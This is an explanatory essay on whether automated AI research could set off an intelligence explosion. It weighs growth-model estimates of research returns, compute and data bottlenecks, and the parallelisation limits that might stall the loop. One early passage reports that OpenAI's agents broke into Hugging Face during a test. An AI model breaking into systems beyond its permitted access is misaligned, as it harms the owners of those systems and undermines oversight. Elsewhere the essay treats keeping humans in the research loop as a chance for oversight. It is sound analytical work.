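In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that their list of limits no longer matters. He assumes what they dispute. A more modest reply is that slow adoption elsewhere need not slow an AI company down. When the company builds a better research assistant, its own staff can use it the same day, without having to protect patients or persuade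 a regulator. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a future in which automation dramatically accelerates AI development while most of the public and most policymakers fail to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be right for years about slow adoption in hospitals and law firms while an intelligence explosion was under way.

Narayanan answers that adoption also limits invention. He argues that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades of trials on real roads. Ajeya Cotra sums up the difficulty in her and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*: developers have to wait for a system to fail in real conditions before they can learn from the failure, and people may not want to be the guinea pigs.

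This argument is strong for driving, medicine and travel booking. It is much weaker for making code run faster or training small models more cheaply, where an AI system can test an idea in the company's data centre and get a result within hours. Slow adoption could still slow the companies down by reducing the revenue that pays for chips, but a self-improvement loop that relied on software improvements alone would not need more chips.

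Events in 2026 also weakened the claim that harm comes only with deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them. AI can do damage while only the company developing it is using it, and few of the safeguards that slow adoption in a hospital apply there.

### Taking the loop seriously without assuming how it ends

By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were giving self-improvement much more attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and list measuring progress towards self-improvement first on its research agenda. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects.

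The essay sorts people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics agree, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people know the obstacles well but treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, the executives predict rapid cures for nearly all diseases, while defenders of existing institutions point out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether trials could safely be made faster, for instance by running some tests in computer simulations.

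On self-improvement, they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results a machine can check and its performance on open-ended work. Most tests of AI research ability use checkable tasks, so rapid progress on them may be weak evidence about full automation. In the group's own experiment, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI report a similar gap. They asked agents to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains.

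Narayanan made a related point this year about an Anthropic chart of how much of its work the company delegates to AI. Delegating a task is not the same as automating it, and automating every task would not automate the whole research process, because people would still do the hard-to-define work between tasks. Even a fully automated process might not speed up progress. Many software firms now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Before AI, individual scientists were already producing more while their collective progress slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone consults similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

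AI could contribute a great deal to AI development even if these doubts are correct. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects AI coding assistants to help bring a year or more of rapid progress, but argues that self-improvement will not lead to a fast takeoff. Jack Clark of Anthropic is more optimistic about full automation but makes a similar distinction. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), he writes that everything is in place to automate the engineering side of AI development, while automating creative research depends on whether current trends continue.

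Narayanan also values the remaining human bottleneck because it gives people a chance to oversee the work. He thinks a fully closed loop, with no people in it, could remove that chance, and that it would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Narayanan is a leading sceptic of the intelligence explosion, but Amodei and Chan et al., who are among the best known for predicting it, also want limits on automated research.

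### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that AI helps with AI research, and they disagree about four further matters.

| Point in dispute | People who give the prediction great weight | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | Automated researchers would multiply faster than ideas become harder to find | Ideas become harder to find in nearly every field, and AI will be no exception |
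| Bottlenecks | Experiments, training runs and human judgement would slow the loop, but leave room for years of progress in months | Any one of them could be enough to prevent an explosion |
| Present contribution | AI is already speeding up progress at the leading companies | AI speeds up tasks that are easy to check, which may add little to progress overall |
| Worth of forecasts | Preparation takes years, so governments must act on uncertain predictions | Governments should measure the present and build resilience to many possible futures |

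The sceptics' forecasting record does not justify confidence either. Thorstad says that people who doubted AI progress have embarrassed themselves by declaring that AI would never do something it then did within six months. He adds that anyone who really knew where AI was heading would be trading on Wall Street instead of telling people, and he is reluctant to forecast at all.

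## Whether research returns are high enough for progress to accelerate

Economists use a standard model to work out whether an automated workforce would grow faster than ideas become harder to find. Charles Jones of Stanford proposed it in 1995 to explain how whole economies grow, and most published estimates for AI rely on it.

### The growth model

Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the research effort that goes into improving it. Chan and colleagues write the model like this, where ^ means "to the power of":

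dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which software quality is rising at a given moment. Dividing both sides by A turns that speed into a growth rate, such as 5% a month, and makes the rest easier to read:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.8, they make progress only 1.74 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, then once the software is twice as good, the same researchers improve it at half the rate. If β is 0, ideas never become harder to find.

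While people do the research, E depends on how many of them the companies hire. With full automation, E depends on A itself. Suppose A measures how efficiently an AI system runs. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on the stock of chips. Putting kA in place of E gives:

growth rate of A = (kA)^λ ÷ A^β = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

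If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so the threshold for acceleration is r = 1.

For the imaginary company that had AI do all its research, λ was 1. When each doubling took three times the work of the one before, β was 1.585 and r was 0.63, so progress slowed down. When each took 1.5 times the work, β was 0.585 and r was 1.71, so progress sped up.

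The ratio r = λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. With λ = 1.4 and β = 1, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.4, but each doubling takes 87% as long as the last.

Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β when the equation is written for dA/dt. His r has the same threshold of 1, but its values are not comparable with estimates of λ/β. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.25.

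### How much harder ideas become

The main evidence that ideas become harder to find comes from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They define research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its number of researchers, and find that it has fallen almost everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is the eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites.

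An earlier version of the study, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), covers the American economy since the 1930s. Research effort grew 23-fold while economic growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

Whether automated research accelerates progress depends on how steeply returns diminish. The working paper estimates β for several fields, assuming that λ is 1.

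| Field | β | r, if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of listed companies, over three decades | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| American economy as a whole | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

Chips have the highest r in the table, even though research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year and research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so β is 7 ÷ 35 = 0.2. Productivity fell quickly because companies kept adding researchers and the technology kept advancing, not because each advance made the next one much harder.

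So the finding that ideas become harder to find in every field, which sceptics often cite, is compatible with values of r from far below 1 to far above it. Automated research would accelerate sharply if AI software resembled chips, but progress would soon fade if it resembled corn. However, Bloom and colleagues measure research by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that r would be lower if only labour increased, as it would if a growing automated workforce shared a fixed stock of chips.

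Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a deeper problem with the figures for the whole economy. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily from 1948 to 2014 that the 66 yearly observations are worth only about three for estimating λ and β separately. They could not even rule out that λ is zero, which would mean extra researchers made no difference. Few people would believe that, but the grounds for rejecting it have to come from outside these data.

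### Estimates for software

It is easier to estimate r than λ or β. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, E^λ ÷ A^β has to stay constant. That happens only if λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A, and it follows that:

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of E

If software efficiency doubles every 12 months and research effort doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5. The data would fit λ = 1.5 and β = 1 just as well as λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4.

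This shortcut can be very inaccurate when growth is uneven. Erdil and colleagues tried it on Stockfish, a free chess program with unusually good records. They had 255 measurements of its progress between 2013 and 2024, and daily counts of its developers' tests. Dividing one growth rate by the other gave an r of 2.4. Fitting the full model gave 0.83. That model can handle sudden jumps, such as the one Stockfish made in 2020 when it adopted a neural network. The standard error was 0.15, so the true value could still be above 1. The tests also use computing power, so the estimate does not measure returns to labour alone.

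For each of the other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one measurement of progress, an average rate over several years. They combined it with a deliberately vague starting assumption that r was as likely to be above 1 as below it and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 37. Their central estimates of r were 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), 1.08 for linear programming and 3.54 for programs that solve logic problems.

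*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies the same method to three subfields of AI, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

| Subfield | 90% range for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38 to 2.71 |
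| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Two of the three ranges include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The range for language models, which matter most for the present debate, is entirely above 1, though only just. All three ranges assume that the model is correct and that papers are a good measure of research, so the real uncertainty is greater. Still, these results are some evidence against the view that diminishing returns would obviously stop an intelligence explosion.

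### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly AI progress could become ten times faster. Their averages across the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how quickly software is reducing the computing power needed for training. The table compares their case with one in which λ is 0.8 and β is 1.

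| Doubling of software quality | Months taken if λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Months taken if λ = 0.8, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Third | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine together | 17 | 75 |

In Chan and colleagues' case, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today. In the other case, the same nine doublings take over six years, and progress slows to less than a third of its original pace. That second case assumes an r of 0.8, which is within two of Ho and Whitfill's three ranges. The published estimates therefore allow both a tenfold acceleration within a year and a half and a steady slowdown.

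The 17 months would be uncertain even if r were known exactly. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most economists expect duplicated work to keep λ at 1 or below, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call estimates above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data are too limited to separate λ from β, and hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate. But the calculation uses the difference between the two exponents, which can vary even when their ratio is fixed. With r still at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if λ is 1 (and β therefore 0.72), and 44 months if λ is 0.5.

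The length of the first doubling matters just as much. Software that doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months improves more than sixfold in a year. Ho and Whitfill assume that language models improve threefold a year, doubling about every seven and a half months. With that slower first doubling, Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β give a tenfold speed-up after about 29 months. If λ is also set to 1, the speed-up takes more than three years.

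The acceleration also has to last for nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement in software. That is not absurd, since the training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits.

In any case, their equation cannot be right for long, because with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold speed-up. Economists developed the model for economies that grow by a few percent a year, and it has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current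 quality of the software limits what extra researchers can achieve. It avoids this problem but is harder to fit to data.

### Why the true value may be lower

The estimates of r use training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers depends on how much compute a finished model needs to run. Better training can produce a more capable model, but it is unclear how many extra researchers that improvement is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that research effort rises in proportion, and call the assumption "potentially questionable".

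If effort grows as A^c instead of in direct proportion to A, progress accelerates only when c × r is above 1. For example, if a fourfold gain in training efficiency is worth only twice as many researchers, c is 0.5 and r would have to be above 2. Cunningham and colleagues split c into two parts that researchers could measure separately: how much more capable a model becomes when algorithms improve, and how much more research it can then do.

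The data also come from years when computing power was growing very quickly. Some of the gains attributed to researchers probably depended on having more chips, especially since some methods work well only at large scale. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical data suggest.

Ho and Whitfill tried to account for chips by measuring research effort with OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025 instead of a count of papers. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.7-fold. They estimated that computing made up about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight. By this measure, research effort grew slightly more than threefold a year. With software efficiency growing threefold a year, r is about 0.95.

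That result is sensitive to the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and the next table shows the value of r that each implies, given OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | r when staff and chips both grow | r when only labour grows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.09 | 0.36 |
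| 10-fold | 2.00 | 0.67 |

Only the last column applies to a software-driven intelligence explosion. If labour has only a third of the weight in research, its growth has a third of the effect, so r falls to a third of its value. Every figure in the column is below 1. Ho and Whitfill note that the same correction would also bring their estimates from papers below 1, since even the 1.9 for language models would become about 0.63.

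This is the most serious objection to the optimistic estimates, but the correction depends on the assumption that labour always has a third of the weight. Spending on chips in 2024 may be a poor guide to what a company could do with millions of automated researchers and a strong reason to economise on experiments.

The tenfold estimate of software progress covers improvements throughout a model's development, whereas the 2.5-fold and 3-fold estimates cover only the initial training on large amounts of text. The tenfold estimate is also recent enough that AI systems were probably already doing some of the research. Measured research effort leaves out their contribution because there are no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research. This omission would make the returns to research look higher than they are.

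### Why it may be higher

Another gap in the data could make estimates of r too low. Most leave out progress made after the initial training, such as better ways of refining a model or connecting it to tools. Counting those gains would raise the growth rate of A, and would also raise r unless the research behind them had grown just as quickly.

The measures of research effort are also too narrow. Advances in one subfield often help another. Most language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision, but papers on vision do not count as research on language. Likewise, OpenAI's staff numbers leave out the academic research it draws on. If the omitted research grew more slowly than the measured research, total effort grew more slowly than measured and r was higher than estimated. Ho and Whitfill think this is plausible, because staff and computing power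 have probably grown faster at AI companies than in universities. But adding every paper on vision would make the measure too broad, since most have little to do with language models.

If automated researchers became more intelligent as well as more numerous, research effort could also grow by more than the model assumes. But intelligence may be growing much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence might lower r.

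More calculations of this kind are unlikely to settle the matter, because they all have to rely on these measurements. Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments, including one to measure how much software progress comes from better training data instead of better algorithms. If most of it comes from data, they would consider an explosion less likely, although AI systems might learn to produce better data themselves. If AI companies reported their research spending, as Chan and colleagues want, economists could estimate r for the companies where an explosion would begin, instead of inferring it from published papers.

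### A burst without lasting acceleration

Progress could still be dramatic for a time even if r is well below 1. The value of r determines what happens in the long run, as Ho and Whitfill note, but full automation could increase research effort suddenly at the start. Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation leaves out this jump because it begins at today's pace.

Suppose that automation gives a company 100 times its research effort and that λ is only 0.5. Progress immediately becomes ten times faster, because 100^0.5 = 10, and the first doubling takes 0.45 months instead of 4.5. If β is 1, then r is 0.5 and each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. Seven doublings still take about 11 months, compared with more than two and a half years at the original pace. The eighth takes five months, which is longer than a doubling took before automation.

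This example assumes that the company has enough chips for all those researchers. If it does, it could make years of progress in months without self-sustaining acceleration, but it would not build systems thousands of times as capable within the following year.

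## Whether compute, time or stubborn tasks would stall the loop

A huge automated workforce would need time and data as well as chips, and some research still takes people. If one of these runs short and nothing can replace it, a larger workforce will spend much of its time waiting. How much a shortage matters depends on how well researchers can work around it. Chan and colleagues name computing power and data among the limits that could slow software progress.

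### Can researchers stand in for chips?

Economists call two inputs substitutes when plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when neither is much use alone. A bakery with one oven gains little from hiring ten more bakers, because bakers and ovens are complements. Automated researchers might substitute for experimental compute by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from each one. But if every good idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of compute, they will have to wait for chips.

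The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this. The table shows how much research effort grows when a company adds researchers but no chips, assuming the two start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | Research effort with 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 time | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
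| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double research effort.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what this means for a software-driven explosion. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the standard growth model. If σ is 1, r has to be multiplied by labour's weight in research, which is why a weight of one third brought the estimates for AI software below the threshold. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case, a constant staff of human researchers could set off an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

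Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace staff with computing will buy much more computing per employee. Whitfill and Wu used data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute to measure how strongly computing per employee responded to relative prices. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that a company whose wages doubled relative to the price of computing would use about six times as much computing per employee.

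Counting experiments instead of raw computing power reverses the answer. Frontier models grew enormously over the decade. If useful experiments have to grow with them, each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though the price of a single calculation fell. Yet computing took a rising share of the companies' spending, which suggests that researchers could not replace experiments. Measured this way, the elasticity is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

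There are good reasons to doubt both estimates. The first uses better data than the second, but if raw computing power were the right measure, adjusting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the result. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when the price of computing was calculated differently.

The second estimate makes the crude assumption that the companies' research compute was a third of their training compute in every year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they based the ratio on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" for that reason. Josh You's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not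 affect the second estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant for a decade, but there is no public evidence that it did.

A company could get round this bottleneck by learning from small experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the computing power reliably predicts what will happen at full size, the company can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would need. A fixed gain like this does not change whether progress accelerates. But if AI systems kept getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, they could keep easing the bottleneck.

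### Improvements that need bigger training runs

Small experiments are a poor guide to which ideas work if the benefits of the best ones appear only at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that this was true of the most important ideas.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this improvement, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from a small language model, first one at a time and then together. They also compared it with an LSTM, an older kind of network available in 2012. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for methods they had not tested brought the total to about 76 times.

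Much of the missing improvement appeared at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began to replace the LSTM in 2017. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gave even early transformers a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, which also matters more in large runs, added a factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the total to a factor of 3,360. The transformer and the better balance accounted for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

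The figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights. The study also leaves out everything since 2023, including most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning. But if the pattern holds, a company with a fixed stock of chips could not make full use of methods that need larger runs. It might also never discover them, because such a method can look ordinary in a small test, or even worse than the one it should replace.

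The pattern also makes r harder to interpret. Software progress measured against an old design can continue simply because training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern technique, mixture of experts. The models become 63% more efficient each year relative to the LSTM but don't improve at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

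Cunningham and colleagues agree that the usual way of measuring progress has this flaw, and describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the available training compute. But they suggest that companies may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If companies or their AI systems had to work with a fixed stock of chips, they would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

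### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days. AI does 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster, in 0.9 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times faster than before. If the AI became another 100 times faster, the project would still take just over 10 days. If it instead learned to do half of the remaining human work, the project would take about six days, or 17 times faster than at the start. Beyond a certain point, how many tasks AI can do matters much more than how fast it does them.

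*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a growth model that, unlike the standard one, separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. In this model, progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same automated workforce is spread over more tasks.

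In the model, unlike in the 100-day project, a company can partly make up for scarce human work by doing more of everything else. For example, a company short of people who can recognise a promising idea could have AI test many more unpromising ones. If tasks can substitute for one another to the degree Tadepalli assumes, unlimited AI labour on 90% of tasks would raise research capacity about 370-fold, instead of tenfold.

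To estimate how quickly capability is improving, Tadepalli uses METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The efficiency estimates come from earlier studies. Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and both values must be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

| Kind of progress | Central estimate of returns | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
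| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Progress accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them, and uncertainty about how quickly it is improving mattered more than all the other uncertainties combined. No simulation produced an explosion when efficiency progress was in its slowest fifth, but 85% did when it was in its fastest fifth.

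The model leaves out experimental and training compute, so its 49% is not an overall probability of an explosion. Its capability estimate may also be too high. The estimate assumes that the tasks AI cannot yet do are mainly longer versions of the tasks it can do, and METR's tasks have clear results that someone can score. If choosing a research direction is hard for some reason other than length, the share of tasks that need people may shrink more slowly. In Tadepalli's model, that share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If 1% of tasks permanently needed people, progress could speed up for a while but would eventually slow.

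### When chips improve too

Limited compute and tasks that still need humans are smaller obstacles if AI improves hardware as well as software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive. For instance, better chips allow more software experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips.

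Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it together. A technology's growth rate rises only if making it 1% better speeds up its further improvement by more than 1%. Suppose that making either software or chips 1% better speeds up its own further improvement by 0.8% and the other's by 0.3%. Neither would accelerate alone, but if both get 1% better, each improves 1.1% faster, so both accelerate.

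Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent AI trends. In it, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this conclusion as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. That condition is demanding, and six years is much slower than the explosion in months that many people fear. Still, the result shows that a bottleneck in software research need not be permanent.

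Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are rough judgements. The hardware loops look more likely to last, but they would take longer because they depend on factories.

### How fast the loop can turn

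Even with unlimited chips and fully automated research, each AI system takes some time to produce an improved successor. Ord shows that this generation time determines whether growth can reach infinity at a fixed date (a vertical asymptote).

If every turn of the loop takes at least a month, at most 24 turns fit into two years. Each turn adds a finite amount of ability, so the total after two years is finite, however large each gain is. Ability could become infinite by a fixed date only if the loop turned infinitely many times before then, so the time per turn would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for all those turns to fit.

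| Length of successive turns, in months | Time needed for infinitely many turns | Can growth reach infinity at a fixed date? |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, ... | Unlimited | No |
| 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4, ... | Unlimited | No |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75, ... | 24 months | Yes |

In the second row, the turns become arbitrarily short, but their total length still grows without limit. In the third row, growth would reach infinity even if every turn added the same small amount. The size of the gains matters much less than how quickly the turns get shorter.

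Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. Suppose an AI system's ability starts at 10 and squares every year, reaching 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. The yearly growth factor rises from 10 to 100 to 10,000, so ability eventually overtakes every exponential curve, yet it is finite at every date. The standard growth equation cannot produce this pattern, because any lasting acceleration in it leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord argues that this intermediate kind of growth is the normal result of a strong feedback loop once a model includes the time each turn of the loop takes.

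The generation time seems unlikely to fall to zero. Developing a new way of making chips can take decades, and improving the initial training of a model takes months. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold (the software that manages its instructions and tools) within seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

Progress could still accelerate dramatically even if each generation of AI took some minimum time to develop. Suppose each system is twice as capable as its predecessor and automation cuts the time between them from a year to a minimum of three months. Growth would speed up from twofold to 16-fold a year as that time fell, then continue at 16-fold a year until the methods approached their limits. Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

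Ord's result also means that an r above 1, measured over a few years, is only limited evidence of what will happen later, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on how the loop behaves throughout its growth.

### More researchers than the work can use

A larger workforce speeds up research only if its members can usefully work at the same time. Trammell (2026) builds this limit into a growth model in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. One reason for the limit is that many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make any of them shorter.

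Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, and copies of a single AI system tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Better tools for dividing and combining work would let more researchers contribute at once. If these tools improved as quickly as the workforce grew, the standard growth model would hold. If they improved more slowly than the workforce grew but faster than AI technology in general, an explosion would still occur, but it would be slower. If they improved only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation could raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

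Trammell expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and records instantly. That could produce a large jump in useful research effort, but only once, and there is hardly any evidence on how quickly coordination would improve afterwards. Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to find the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work.

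### Data, and progress confined to a few skills

AI systems also need data to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering internet text more carefully seems to give a one-time boost. Data for refining a model after its initial training should be easier to expand, and AI systems could help produce it, for example by designing practice problems that a machine can mark. Such problems are much easier to design in mathematics and programming than in fields that depend on context or on knowledge people never write down. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make acceleration uneven than to stop it everywhere.

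Cunningham and colleagues use a model to show that acceleration could stay uneven for a long time. The model separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. Whether algorithmic progress accelerates doesn't depend on the broad abilities. Whether progress in the broad abilities also accelerates depends on how much each further improvement in algorithms helps them, which could decline if data for them is scarce.

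A narrow measure could even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time an AI system works before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, that time becomes infinite, but the system's reliability has only reached 100%. Similarly, an AI system with an infinite score on METR's measure of task length could do every task of the kind METR tests, yet it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

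Acceleration could also end once AI has improved everything it is good at improving. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that cost $1 million each. AI cuts the cost of the first part by a factor of 100, to $10,000, so the total falls from $2 million to $1.01 million. Progress looks fast while this is happening, but further improvements to the first part can save at most another $10,000. For progress to continue, AI has to start improving the second part.

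There is some evidence that today's agents run out of improvements quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed gained. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The results come from a single run on one problem, so they don't show when better agents would stop making progress.

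Cunningham and colleagues point out that rapid gains in narrow skills could also lead to broader progress. While trying to improve its score on a test, an AI system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

### Which bottlenecks stop acceleration and which only cap it

The next table considers acceleration that would have to sustain itself through software alone, with no growth in chips or human researchers.

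| Bottleneck | Effect on self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|
| Experimental compute | Prevents it if researchers cannot replace experiments or learn enough from small ones |
| Training compute | Prevents it if new algorithms keep needing larger runs |
| Tasks only people can do | Prevent it if some of them stay beyond AI for good, or if AI takes them over too slowly |
| Limits on working at the same time | Prevent it if coordination improves too slowly |
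| Minimum generation time | Allows it for a while, then caps the speed |
| Data | Probably confines it to skills that are easy to check |

The stock of chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so a shortage of compute would tie AI progress to that growth rather than stop it. Local opposition to data centres could slow the growth. It helped cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

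Most of these bottlenecks would also allow a large jump before they slowed progress, but limited experimental compute could prevent the jump entirely. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is close to zero, 100 times as many researchers would achieve almost nothing extra.

AI companies could learn far more about this than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of AI labour and compute for experiments, then compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

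## What AI is measured to contribute to AI research today

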